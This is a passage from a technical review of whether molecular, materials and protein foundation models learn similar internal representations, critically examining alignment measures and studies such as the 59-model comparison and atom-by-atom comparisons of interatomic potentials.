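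They found something similar when they retrained a small image classifier. The two versions had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This is evidence against inferring similar representations from similar accuracy. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly identical outputs, because the outputs of these two differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. In a separate toy task, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar representations, which fits the argument from size.

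A stricter measure of closeness gives a better guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They prove that a small enough average difference in logits implies nearly linearly equivalent representations. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits if no probability falls below some floor τ, but the limit is usually too loose to help:

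(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL.

For two protein models that give every amino acid a probability of at least 0.001, the multiplier is about 190,000. The models could give the likely residues nearly the same probabilities at every position and still have very different vectors.

### What the training procedure and objective decide

Two training runs can also reach the same minimum loss with different internal distances. Shi and colleagues analyse this in a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. If the input is a single number x, the encoder stores ex and the decoder multiplies it by w, so every pair with ew = 1 reconstructs x perfectly. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps, e² − w² stays constant. A run that starts with e² − w² = 0 ends at e = w = 1, while a run that starts with e² − w² = 3.75 ends at e = 2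 and w = ½.

When a representation consists of many numbers, random starting weights stretch its axes by different amounts in each run. Shi and colleagues prove that CKA between two such runs then stays below 1 no matter how much data they have. Weight decay removes the difference because, for two weights e and w with a given product, the penalty e² + w² is smallest when they are equal. In their experiments without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met the set tolerances for neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards.

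Results from larger networks only partly matched the theorem. In image networks trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable. Ordinary training may also align models by itself. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang that, in certain deep linear networks, the finite steps of stochastic gradient descent favour solutions that match up to rotation, even though most equally good solutions do not match.

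The distances also depend on the training objective. The PMI result holds for two common contrastive losses, but another, the spectral contrastive loss, has an optimum at the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms. In the solvent log, this changes methanol's squared distance to ethanol from 0.58 to 1 and its squared distance to benzene from 4.03 to 3.25. Methanol is still closer to ethanol, but the squared distance to benzene is now about three times as large instead of seven times.

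Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised contrastive model. With enough data, learners with the two objectives agree on the order of all distances, and therefore on every neighbour, but CKA between them stays below 1. Even for eight test inputs, no pair of learners agreed on the full order with about 270 million examples, while 94 of 96 pairs did with about 17 billion. The prediction failed in real image networks, where all 64 pairs trained with different objectives on 500,000 images disagreed even about neighbours.

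### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives another reason to expect an object to have similar neighbours in different networks. In its model, each object has a short list of attributes that is the same for every network. Each network represents the object as a weighted sum of vectors for those attributes, plus noise, and uses its own weights and vectors. If the attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the similarity between two objects' representations depends mainly on how many attributes the objects share.

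Suppose each molecule has 20 attributes with equal weights, and that overlap between attribute vectors and noise together contribute at most 0.1 to any similarity. Bangachev and colleagues' bounds then imply that two molecules that share at least 10 attributes have a similarity of at least 0.4 in every such network, and that any pair with a similarity of at least 0.4 shares at least 6 attributes. The networks therefore broadly agree on which molecules are close, but they can disagree about pairs that share between 6 and 10 attributes and about distances between dissimilar molecules.

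In support of their theory, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from image and text models. These features typically agreed across models more than the original vectors did. However, the theory assumes that models share a list of attributes, so it cannot explain why a string-based model and an interatomic potential would learn the same attributes.

### Predictions for models of matter

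Theory comes closest to guaranteeing convergence for general language models. If two of them have vectors with the same number of dimensions and nearly equal logits across a large vocabulary, their last layers should be close to linearly equivalent, including for molecules written as text. This does not extend to earlier layers, and even the last layers can differ in which molecules are neighbours.

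Two accurately trained interatomic potentials should predict similar energies and forces, but this leaves their internal features largely unconstrained. Similar architectures, weight decay and training data could still make those features similar, so a close match between them would not by itself show that physics had determined the representation.

Models trained on molecular strings and models trained on atomic coordinates should most plausibly agree about broad neighbourhoods, as should models of protein sequences and models of protein backbones. For example, molecules with similar bonding should be close together in both kinds of molecular model. Theory gives little reason to expect the distances between dissimilar molecules to match. Even agreement on neighbours depends on shared attributes or shared co-occurrence statistics, which no theorem derives from chemistry, so whether trained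 molecular and protein models agree in this way has to be tested empirically.

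## A comparison of 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins

Edamadaka and three colleagues at MIT released their comparison of scientific foundation models as a preprint in December 2025. They list 59 models, but some networks appear more than once.

| Kind of model | Entries | Which models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interatomic potentials | 34 | 10 Orb, 10 EquiformerV2, 8 MACE, 3 eSEN, 2 UMA, 1 PET-MAD |
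| Other molecular models | 4 | MoLFormer, ChemBERTa, ChemGPT, Geom2Vec |
| General language models | 9 | DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT OSS, each with three kinds of prompt |
| Protein models | 11 | 3 ESM-2, 2 ESMC, ProstT5 and ESM3 (each listed for sequences and for structures), ESM-IF1, ProteinMPNN |
| Random baseline | 1 | No trained model |

That makes about 50 separately trained networks, which are far from an even sample of existing models. Of the 34 entries for interatomic potentials, 28 list only training data from three overlapping collections of inorganic crystals.

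The inputs came from five datasets:

| Dataset | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| QM9 | About 134,000 organic molecules with at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, close to their lowest-energy shapes |
| OMol25 | Over 100 million molecular structures, including biomolecules, electrolytes and metal complexes, many of them large or distorted |
| sAlex | A varied subset of the roughly 10 million crystals in the Alexandria database, at equilibrium |
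| OMat24 | Over 118 million inorganic structures, including crystals with deliberately displaced atoms |
| RCSB Protein Data Bank | Over 200,000 experimentally determined structures, mostly of proteins |

Edamadaka and colleagues drew 50,000 structures at random from each dataset. They took one vector per structure from each model's last hidden layer, averaging over atoms where necessary, and scaled it so that its largest entry was 1. They then calculated CKNNA for every pair of models with k = 25.

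### Agreement within and across input types

The preprint by Edamadaka and colleagues shows the CKNNA scores for QM9 as a shaded grid and describes most of the results in words. Interatomic potentials align strongly with one another, and so do models that take strings as input. Alignment between the two groups is weaker and is strongest for the Orb potentials. MoLFormer aligns particularly well with Orb V2 and Orb V3. On crystals from OMat24, potentials trained on the same data align most closely.

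Two versions of Orb V3 in the QM9 grid provide a nearly controlled comparison. The "conservative" version calculates forces as the slope of the predicted energy, while the "direct" version predicts forces separately. Both have about 25.5 million parameters and are available for the same training sets. The conservative version is also trained with a penalty for energies that change when the structure rotates. It aligns strongly with MACE and EquiformerV2, which have rotational symmetry built into their designs, while the direct version aligns weakly with them. Training can apparently replace much of what built-in symmetry contributes, though the two versions differ in both the force calculation and the penalty.

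*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) reports a similar split on crystals from the Materials Project database. The final layers of MACE and CHGNet had a CKA above 0.8. Orb V2 scored below 0.4 against both of them and against a third potential, SevenNet, yet some properties could be predicted about as well from its representation as from MACE's. Orb V2 is therefore far from MACE on crystals, although it is among MoLFormer's closest matches on small molecules. The two results don't contradict each other, because the inputs and measures differ, but the pattern fits poorly with the idea that good models all lie close to one common representation.

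Edamadaka and colleagues concede that the scores between strings and coordinates may look low beside those within each group, but note that they exceed the highest scores reported between vision and language models. The best-known vision-language score is the 0.16 found by Huh and colleagues, but they measured mKNN on about a thousand captioned images and used the best pair of layers, whereas Edamadaka and colleagues measured CKNNA on 50,000 molecules at one fixed layer. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) treats mKNN's dependence on sample size as a defect and prefers information imbalance partly for that reason.

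The larger sample and the fixed layer both put the molecular models at a disadvantage. An mKNN of 0.16 on 50,000 molecules would be more than 300 times chance. CKNNA has no simple formula for its chance level, which Shi and colleagues note has to be estimated by shuffling the pairings. The random baseline does not do this. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation in a sample this large. It is much less clear how much two models need to have in common to reach such a score.

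### What small molecules make easy

MoLFormer shows some agreement with an interatomic potential, even though it reads SMILES strings, which do not record a molecule's shape. Edamadaka and colleagues point out that QM9 contains molecules very near their lowest-energy shapes. For a small relaxed molecule, the bonding recorded in a SMILES string largely determines where the atoms are, so the string and the coordinates carry almost the same information.

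This explanation is plausible, but it also limits the result. QM9 has only one geometry per molecule, so it cannot test the models on differences like the one between ethanol's two shapes. A dataset with several shapes of each molecule, some of them strained, would test whether the agreement extends beyond bonding.

Part of the agreement could come simply from the chemical formula, which averaging over atoms makes easy to recover. Before an interatomic potential mixes in information about neighbouring atoms, its averaged vector for ethanol is two ninths of the carbon vector, six ninths of the hydrogen vector and one ninth of the oxygen vector. Steier measured the effect of composition on 2,000 molecules from QM9, using the HOMO–LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals. In SchNet, an older network of this type, the averaged starting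 vectors explained 39 per cent of the variation in the gap. After Steier subtracted what a linear fit to composition could predict, they explained none of it.

Formula alone can also produce a sizeable neighbour score. Steier's random sample contained 150 groups of molecules with the same formula, and in a sample of 50,000 most of those groups would have more than 25 members. Imagine two models that register the formula and nothing else. In a group of N molecules, each model in effect picks 25 neighbours at random from the same N − 1 candidates, so the two share a fraction 25/(N − 1) of them on average. Added up over the N members, that comes to about 25, whatever the size of the group. The mKNN is then roughly

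150 × 25 / 50,000 = 0.075.

That score is 150 times the chance level and nearly half of 0.16, even though the two models have no information about how the atoms are connected. If the scores between string models and potentials do exceed 0.16, formula is unlikely to account for all of the agreement, but it could account for a good part of it. Random vectors are too weak a baseline to detect this, and a representation built from element counts would be a better baseline. Edamadaka and colleagues subtracted a linear fit to element counts from the energies they used to rank models by accuracy, but they did not make the same correction to the representations.

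Another weakness of the QM9 result is that most of the potentials were trained on crystals rather than molecules. In a separate analysis of QM9, Edamadaka and colleagues used distance correlation instead of CKNNA, reasoning that neighbourhoods may be less meaningful for inputs unlike the training data. This concern also applies to the CKNNA scores between string models and potentials. It is eased somewhat because CKNNA and distance correlation rise and fall together across pairs of models on small molecules, although a shared sensitivity to composition could raise both.

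### Does a similar dimension mean similar content?

The models' representations had an intrinsic dimension of about 5 on QM9, 8 on sAlex, and 10 on both OMat24 and OMol25. Within each dataset, the values were fairly similar, even for models with different architectures and training data. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a "universal, relatively low-dimensional structure".

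The dimension of the representations changes more with the dataset than one would expect if it described a structure the models share. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute the changes to the inputs. OMat24 includes distorted crystals and sAlex does not, and OMol25 has larger and more varied molecules than QM9. But if the variety of the inputs determines the dimension, models can have the same dimension without having learned the same things.

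Suppose thousands of ethanol structures differ only in the length of the carbon–oxygen bond and the rotation of the hydroxyl group. These structures form a two-dimensional surface. If a model's vectors change smoothly with both quantities, and no two structures get the same vector, the vectors also form a two-dimensional surface. One model could spread the structures out mainly by bond length and another mainly by rotation. The structures would then have different neighbours in the two models, but both models would have an intrinsic dimension of 2. A network with random weights could easily have an intrinsic dimension of 2 as well.

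The estimated dimensions differed among real models. They were lowest for models whose vectors do not change when the structure rotates. They were higher for equivariant models, whose vectors also carry information about orientation, and for models with no built-in symmetry. On QM9, the general language models and the random vectors had much higher dimensions than the models trained on molecules or crystals, so the method does not always give a low value. Random vectors are a weak baseline, though, because they do not depend on the molecule.

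When given SMILES strings, the language models aligned strongly with the string-based chemistry models, even though the language models' representations had much higher dimensions. Representations can therefore have similar neighbours without having matching dimensions.

Steier's results illustrate how much the content of representations can vary among models that process identical molecules. After removing the effect of composition from the representations of ten models, Steier used a linear fit to predict the HOMO–LUMO gap from what remained. The fit explained 8 per cent of the variation in the gap for the lowest-scoring model and 53 per cent for another. A linear fit detects only information that is linearly encoded, so the lowest-scoring model may contain more information about the gap than its score suggests. Even so, the representations differ in a way that a count of dimensions would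 not reveal.

### The tree of models

Edamadaka and colleagues summarised the alignment scores in what they call an evolutionary tree. For each model, they divided its CKNNA scores with all the models, including itself, by their total to get a profile that sums to 1. The distance between two models is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their profiles, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap.

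For example, suppose models P and Q score 0.6 with each other and each scores 0.2 with a third model, R. Their profiles over P, Q and R are (0.56, 0.33, 0.11) and (0.33, 0.56, 0.11), while R's is (0.14, 0.14, 0.71). P and Q are 0.20 apart, and each is 0.55 from R. When more models are compared, two can be close partly because they resemble the same other models.

Neighbour joining, an algorithm biologists use to reconstruct the descent of species, converts the distances into a tree. It repeatedly merges a pair of models that are close to each other and, on average, far from the rest. The method produces a tree from any table of distances, so the branches show similarity but are not evidence of a common origin.

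Models in the tree group first by training dataset, then by how they treat rotation, then by architecture. MACE-OFF and MACE-MP have very similar architectures but are far apart in the tree. MACE-OFF was trained on organic molecules and MACE-MP on crystals. MACE-OFF is closer to the string-based models than to most other potentials. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that training data shapes a representation more than architecture does. But MACE-OFF and MACE-MP also learned energies from different types of DFT calculation, so the distance between them could come from the structures, the energy labels or both.

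### From "modest" to "highly aligned"

Edamadaka and colleagues described the same project more cautiously in two earlier abstracts, written for workshops at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The shorter abstract, labelled work in progress, covered 49 models, and the other covered roughly 50.

| Version | Models | Alignment measures | Agreement across input types | Convergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
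| Shorter abstract | 49 | 2 | "modest" for molecules and materials | "some hint" |
| Longer abstract | About 50 | 3 | "modest" for molecules and materials | "evidence" |
| Preprint | 59 | 4 | "highly aligned" | "strong evidence" |

Some of the change is based on new results. The preprint's main evidence for convergence, which neither abstract mentions, is that potentials become more similar to the best model as their energy errors fall. But all the potentials take coordinates as input, so this trend does not strengthen the case that string models and potentials agree, and it cannot explain why "modest" disappeared.

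All three versions describe the agreement between protein sequence models and protein structure models as strong, and in the preprint it is nearly twice the best cross-modal agreement for small molecules. The phrase "highly aligned" covers proteins, pairs of potentials and pairs of string models, but also the weaker matches between strings and coordinates. "Modest" is still the better word for those weaker matches, because they are low compared with agreement between models that take the same type of input and high only compared with agreement between vision and language models.

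The preprint is also inconsistent about small molecules. According to its abstract, models trained on different datasets represent them in highly similar ways. In the discussion, Edamadaka and colleagues report that such models frequently learn "orthogonal, non-overlapping representations", based on the information imbalance on QM9. The claim in the abstract is the more confident of the two, and although the measures differ, both claims can hardly be true of the same pairs of models.

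Press coverage made a stronger claim. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture of matter* reports the poor results on unfamiliar structures, but the alignment scores don't support "the same" in its headline.

### Comparing finished models

Edamadaka and colleagues used models that other groups had already trained, so they could cover a wide range of designs without training each model themselves. That range makes it hard to dismiss all of the agreement between models as a peculiarity of one architecture. The 59 entries give 1,711 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because many entries are different sizes or versions of the same model.

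Comparing finished models reveals less about causes, because the models tend to differ in data, objective, size and design all at once. Retraining can separate these factors. Steier trained two copies of a MACE network on QM9 for the same number of passes through the data, one to predict the HOMO–LUMO gap and the other to predict energy. With composition removed, the first copy's representation explained 44 per cent of the variation in the gap, and the second's explained only 8 per cent. For PaiNN, another network for molecules, the figures were 53 and 31 per cent, though its energy version predicted energy poorly. The training target can evidently reorganise a representation even when the architecture and the molecules stay the same, and nearly all the potentials in the 59-model study are trained to predict energy or forces.

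Researchers can also change the alignment deliberately. *Classical structural priors improve neural molecular representations in molecule language models* (2026) describes an extra training term that pulls a model's representations of molecules towards their fingerprints, which are lists of the substructures each molecule contains. The models' text representations also moved towards the fingerprints, although the term applied only to the molecular side. In one model, MolCA, the strongest version of the term gave the most orderly representation but made the model worse at retrieval. This is a reason for caution about Edamadaka and colleagues' proposal to use representational alignment as a benchmark of quality, because a model can become less useful as it becomes more aligned with a sensible reference.

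Averaging over atoms also limits the comparison, and adding more models would not fix this. Two potentials can produce similar average vectors for whole molecules but differ in which individual atoms they represent as similar. For example, one potential might place the ethanol carbon next to the oxygen close to ethanol's other carbon, while another might place it close to the carbon in methanol. Only comparing the atom vectors themselves would reveal this difference.

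## Interatomic potentials compared atom by atom

Two research groups have compared interatomic potentials using the vectors of individual atoms and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Li and Walsh (2026), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, conclude that seven potentials converge towards a shared geometry, while Chorna and colleagues conclude that four encode chemistry in "significantly distinct ways".

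Kakar's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, an announcement from Li and Walsh's university, calls the models' ways of organising atoms "remarkably similar" but doesn't mention that the models often disagree about which atoms are most alike. Li and Walsh compared finished models without testing whether agreement rises with accuracy, so their results measure alignment rather than convergence.

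### Describing an atom by its similarity to anchors

Li and Walsh ran seven potentials on 27,136 crystals and saved a vector for each of the 282,847 atoms. Three are different sizes of MACE-MP-0, trained on the MPtrj dataset. The other four, trained on OMat24, are another MACE model, a SevenNet model, and the conservative and direct versions of Orb V3. MACE and SevenNet have rotational symmetry built in, but Orb V3 does not.

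The vectors have 128 numbers in MACE and 256 in Orb V3. To give all seven models the same coordinates, Li and Walsh used an existing method called relative representations. They chose K reference atoms, called anchors, and described every atom by its similarity to each anchor within the same model. If e is an atom's vector and a₁ to a_K are the anchors' vectors, the new description is

z = (cos(e, a₁), …, cos(e, a_K)).

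The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a model gives an oxygen atom the vector (3, 4) and two anchors the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The oxygen's new description is (0.6, 0.8). A second model might rotate this arrangement by 90 degrees and double its size, putting the oxygen at (−8, 6) and the anchors at (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The description stays the same. If the second model instead stretched the first axis threefold, the description would be (0.91, 0.41). The method therefore removes differences in rotation and overall scale, but not uneven stretching.

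Li and Walsh tried between 3 and 400 anchors and settled on 100, because the layout of the atoms hardly changed beyond that. They chose the anchors by grouping MACE-small's vectors into clusters and taking a representative atom from each, then used the same atoms as anchors in the other models. The anchors therefore cover MACE-small's space well but may cover the other spaces less evenly. Random anchors gave more skewed layouts, especially for Orb V3.

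Li and Walsh's preprint (2025) of the same title reports the same alignment scores. Only the range of the new coordinates differs numerically, which the preprint gives as 0 to 1 and the published version corrects to −1 to 1.

### A shared periodic table

After the projection, all seven models had a similar large-scale layout. Three anchors were enough to separate transition metals from halogens and from the oxygen and sulphur group. When Li and Walsh averaged the vectors for each element, elements in the same column of the periodic table clustered together, and fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine lay along a smooth path. The clusters were compact for MACE and SevenNet and skewed for Orb V3.

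As a control, Li and Walsh applied the same projection to a MACE network with about 3.8 million random weights. Its atoms showed no chemical pattern, so the projection does not produce the periodic layout by itself. However, they judged this by eye. The control also cannot show what kind of training is needed, since a model that had learned only which elements tend to replace one another in crystals might also produce a periodic layout.

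As a control, the published version adds Chemeleon, a model that generates crystal structures and was trained on similar crystals but without energies or forces. Its vectors mixed chemically related elements with others. Li and Walsh conclude that the periodic layout requires training on physical quantities and cannot come from the distribution of the training data alone. One comparison is not enough to establish this, because Chemeleon also has a different design and objective. Training the same network with and without energies would be a fairer test.

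### Agreement on the whole, disagreement about neighbours

Li and Walsh measured overall agreement with Procrustes analysis, which rotates one model's cloud of points to fit the other's as closely as possible. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. MACE variants scored above 0.86 with one another, among the best matches, as expected for models with nearly the same design and, in three cases, the same training data.

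Li and Walsh describe the score as unaffected by scale, but their formula does not rescale the clouds. Two clouds of the same shape would score only 0.6 if one were three times the size of the other, so the score could understate some of the agreement between models. If most of the spread in the vectors is between elements, the score could also be high because two models arrange the elements alike, even if they arrange atoms of the same element differently.

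Neighbour overlap stayed below 0.38 for every pair of models. Li and Walsh divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct atoms on the two lists, so their scores must be converted before they can be compared with other mKNN scores. Two lists of ten with five atoms in common would score 0.33 on their scale and 0.5 on the usual one. An average of 0.38 on their scale corresponds to between 0.38 and 0.55 on the usual one. For any k up to 100, the chance level with this many atoms is below 0.0004, so the best pairs agree far more than unrelated models would.

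However, some of this agreement may come from symmetry alone. Symmetry makes many atoms in a crystal equivalent, and a model with built-in symmetry gives equivalent atoms the same vector. If a crystal has four equivalent oxygen atoms, the vector for each is at distance zero from the other three. Any two models with built-in symmetry will agree on those neighbours, whatever they have learned. The random MACE network has the same symmetry, so its neighbour overlap with the trained models would be a better baseline than chance.

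Li and Walsh also found more overlap between the original vectors than between the projected ones. This is a weakness of the projection, since they required it to preserve neighbourhoods as far as possible.

### Polymorphs, reactions and stitching

Every model now describes an atom by its similarity to the same 100 anchors, so Li and Walsh could add and subtract vectors and compare the results across models. They represented each material by the average of its atoms' vectors. The table gives the cosine similarity between each model's result and MACE-large's.

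| Model | Na₃MnCoNiO₆ | Difference between two forms of TiO₂ | Reaction that forms BaTiO₃ | Stitched reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACE-medium | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| MACE-small | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| SevenNet (OMat24) | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| MACE (OMat24) | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Orb V3 conservative | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Orb V3 direct | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

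Most models agree fairly well on the first material, an oxide with five elements. But a similarity of 0.79 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical similarity between two different materials.

The titanium dioxide test is more demanding. It compares two polymorphs of TiO₂, which are crystals with the same formula but different arrangements of atoms. Within each model, the two polymorphs had nearly identical vectors, with similarities of at least 0.95. Li and Walsh subtracted one vector from the other to remove what the two have in common. The small differences that remained pointed in rather different directions from model to model. Li and Walsh give the agreement as 0.40 or less, although their table lists 0.46 and 0.47 for two of the MACE models.

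This test covers only one pair of crystals, but it is the one where recognising the elements helps least, and it shows the weakest agreement. Even MACE-medium, which was trained on the same data as MACE-large, reached only 0.46. Li and Walsh suggest that averaging over atoms smooths away the distortions that distinguish polymorphs.

The reaction test subtracted the vectors of the starting materials from that of barium titanate, BaTiO₃. The stitching test took the starting materials' vectors from MACE-large and the product's vector from another model. Unlike Bansal and colleagues' stitching of network layers, this test combined only vectors and did not check whether the result predicts an energy.

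Conservative Orb V3 unexpectedly scored 0.82 when stitched to MACE-large, well above the two other OMat24 models with built-in symmetry. The lengths of the vectors may explain this. For the five-element oxide, the projected vector is 0.68 long in conservative Orb V3, 1.53 in MACE-large and 5.44 in the OMat24 version of MACE. A short vector changes the stitched result very little, so most of the result still comes from MACE-large, while a long vector outweighs MACE-large's contribution.

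The reaction vector has a length of 1.26 in Li and Walsh's table. If MACE-large's product vector has a length of 1.5 and its combined starting materials have a length of 2.3, both of which are guesses, leaving out the product would still give a similarity of 0.80 to the correct reaction vector. A high stitching score therefore need not mean that two models are compatible. Repeating the test with the wrong product would show how much the product contributes.

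### Rebuilding one model's features from another's

Chorna and colleagues calculated reconstruction errors between four potentials on 258,561 atoms from the test part of MAD, a varied dataset that covers 85 elements. They held back 1,000 atoms for testing and used the rest to fit the maps between models. For each model, the table gives the average error in reconstructing the other three from it.

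| Model | Training structures | Numbers per atom | Mean global error | Mean local error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACE-MP-0b3 | 1.58 million | 144 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| PET-MAD | 96,000 | 512 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| DPA-3.1 | 163 million | 240 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| UMA-S-1P1 | 569 million | 128 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Across all pairs of different models, the mean error was 0.66 with one linear map for all atoms and 0.37 with a separate map for each neighbourhood. Chorna and colleagues call these errors large and attribute the differences to the models' architectures, settings and training. The mean errors between MACE models trained on different datasets were lower, at 0.31 and 0.12 respectively.

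Each model's features have a total variance of 1, so squaring an error gives the share of the variance that the map fails to reproduce. The single linear map, with an error of 0.66, leaves about 44 per cent unexplained and recovers roughly 56 per cent. The local maps, with an error of 0.37, recover roughly 86 per cent. The models therefore have a lot in common, although a single linear map misses much of it.

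The test may also have been somewhat easy. Chorna and colleagues chose the test atoms individually, so other atoms from the same structures could remain in the data used for fitting. Some of these would have had nearly the same surroundings as the test atoms, which would particularly help the local maps. Holding back whole structures would probably raise the errors.

PET-MAD was the best at reconstructing the other models even though it had by far the smallest training set. Chorna and colleagues checked whether it had benefited from being tested on data like its training data, and found similar trends on crystals from the Alexandria database. PET-MAD also has the most numbers per atom, which gives a linear map more inputs. MACE-MP-0b3 was the easiest model to reconstruct and DPA-3.1 the hardest.

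The errors were lower, at 0.54 and 0.30, for features from an earlier stage of each network, after the model has finished combining information about neighbouring atoms but before the final layers that lead to the energy. So in these four models, the features become less alike in the layers closest to the prediction, even though all the models predict the same kind of quantity.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Li and Walsh's highest overall scores come from closely related MACE models, and Chorna and colleagues also found that different sizes of MACE-MP could reconstruct one another almost perfectly. Both studies found substantial differences between architectures, and Li and Walsh cite Chorna and colleagues' paper as evidence of the same kind of local divergence. The potentials appear to arrange the elements in broadly the same way but to represent finer variations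 in an atom's surroundings differently.

### Does Orb V3 resemble MACE?

The results for Orb V3 are harder to reconcile. In the 59-model study, Edamadaka and colleagues found that conservative Orb V3 aligned strongly with MACE. Li and Walsh, however, found almost no overlap between Orb V3's neighbours and those of any model with built-in symmetry, including MACE.

| | Edamadaka and colleagues | Li and Walsh |
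| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | 50,000 small molecules | 282,847 atoms in 27,136 crystals |
| Vectors | One average per molecule | One per atom |
| Score | CKNNA with 25 neighbours | Share of neighbours in common |
| Conservative Orb V3 and MACE | Strong alignment | Near-zero overlap |
| Direct Orb V3 and MACE | Weak alignment | Near-zero overlap |

Shi and colleagues list several possible causes: the studies used different scores and data, one compared averages while the other compared individual atoms, and the anchor projection could have changed the neighbours. Shi and colleagues say that Li and Walsh don't state whether they calculated neighbour overlap before or after the projection. But Li and Walsh remark that the overlap dropped from its value in the original spaces, which implies that they calculated it after the projection.

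The choice of score is unlikely to be the main cause. CKNNA counts only shared neighbours, so it can hardly be high when there are almost none, unless the few shared pairs have unusually large similarities.

Averaging is a more plausible cause. Chorna and colleagues found that different models' maps of whole structures were loosely alike when each structure was represented only by its average atom vector. When they added statistics, up to the eighth order, on how atoms vary within a structure, the resemblance largely disappeared and the mean reconstruction errors rose to 0.87 and 0.83. Part of that rise may reflect a harder fitting problem, since PET-MAD's description of each structure grew from 512 numbers to 4,096 and there were only 9,461 structures. Still, the result supports the idea that averages can hide differences in how models represent individual atoms.

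Orientation could explain why averaging matters so much for Orb V3. When Li and Walsh rotated a crystal of barium cerate, the MACE vectors stayed the same but the Orb V3 vectors changed. They also followed a vibration in tin selenide that has two low-energy positions equivalent by symmetry, and both versions of Orb V3 gave the two positions different vectors. The conservative version's rotation penalty acts on the predicted energy, so the vector used to predict that energy can still change.

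Equivalent atoms in a crystal often have surroundings oriented in different directions, so Orb V3 can give them different vectors even when MACE gives them similar ones. This would lower the overlap between the two models' nearest neighbours for single atoms, and averaging over the crystal would cancel some of the effect. Averaging each atom's Orb V3 vector over many rotations of the crystal would test this explanation. If the overlap with MACE rose sharply, orientation would be a large part of the cause.

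Averaging may not explain everything. Li and Walsh's vectors for whole materials are also averages, but for the five-element oxide, the direct version of Orb V3 was closer to MACE-large (0.79) than the conservative version was (0.54), the opposite of the order Edamadaka and colleagues found. One oxide is weak evidence, but it suggests that the difference between molecules and crystals also matters. Steier's low scores between Orb V2 and MACE on crystals, which did not involve anchors, suggest the same.

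The training data differ as well. According to *Orb-v3* (2025) by Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues, the OMat24 versions of Orb V3 were trained only on the part of that dataset that comes from molecular dynamics simulations, so two models labelled OMat24 may have been trained on different structures. Li and Walsh used only these versions, whereas Edamadaka and colleagues averaged their scores over several versions of Orb V3, including direct models trained on a conservative model's predictions.

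Shi and colleagues propose separating the causes by calculating both scores on the same inputs and features, before and after the anchor projection. A full version would compare Orb V3 with MACE on both molecules and crystals, using both single atoms and averages. Li and Walsh have published their atom vectors, so researchers could do the crystal half without running the models again. If conservative Orb V3 matched MACE on crystals only after the atom vectors were averaged, averaging would be the main cause. If the two matched for single atoms in the original vectors, the projection would be the main cause. If they matched only on molecules, the strong alignment in the 59-model study would hold for small molecules but not for the crystals that both models were built to simulate.

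## Protein sequence models and protein structure models

Representations from models that take different kinds of input align most closely for proteins. In the 59-model study, Edamadaka and colleagues found that protein sequence models and protein structure models align nearly twice as strongly as the best-matched string models and interatomic potentials do for small molecules. They used the same score for both comparisons, but the small molecules came from QM9 and the proteins from the Protein Data Bank, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

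The 11 protein entries come from six families of models, two of which appear on both sides of the comparison.

| Family | Sequence entries | Structure entries | Training data listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2 | 3 | 0 | UniRef50 |
| ESMC | 2 | 0 | UniRef50 |
| ProstT5 | 1 | 1 | UniRef50, Protein Data Bank |
| ESM3 | 1 | 1 | UniRef50, Protein Data Bank |
| ESM-IF1 | 0 | 1 | Protein Data Bank |
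| ProteinMPNN | 0 | 1 | Protein Data Bank |

Seven sequence entries and four structure entries make 28 pairs. In two of them, both entries are the same network (ProstT5 or ESM3) given the protein in two forms. Another 16 include ProstT5, ESM3 or both, which were each trained on sequences and structures together. Only 10 pairs compare a model trained on sequences alone with a dedicated structure model. An average for those 10 would be more informative than the overall ratio.

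Even those 10 pairs are not fully independent. Edamadaka and colleagues list only the Protein Data Bank as training data for ESM-IF1, but the title of the paper they cite for it includes the phrase "millions of predicted structures". Models compute these structures from sequences, so ESM-IF1 probably learned partly from another model's predictions of how sequences fold.

The two kinds of model also have nearly the same target, since ESM-2 and ProteinMPNN both predict amino acids. The comparison uses vectors from just before this prediction, so their average over a protein could largely reflect how much of each amino acid the protein contains or the model predicts. Two proteins rich in alanine and leucine might then be neighbours in both models even if their folds differ. MoLFormer and an interatomic potential share no such target, which could explain part of the factor of two. A baseline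 of twenty numbers, the share of each amino acid in the protein, would help to measure this effect.

### How predicting amino acids can teach a model about folds

Edamadaka and colleagues offer a different explanation: large sequence models implicitly learn the constraints that folding puts on a sequence. The models could learn these constraints from positions that mutate together.

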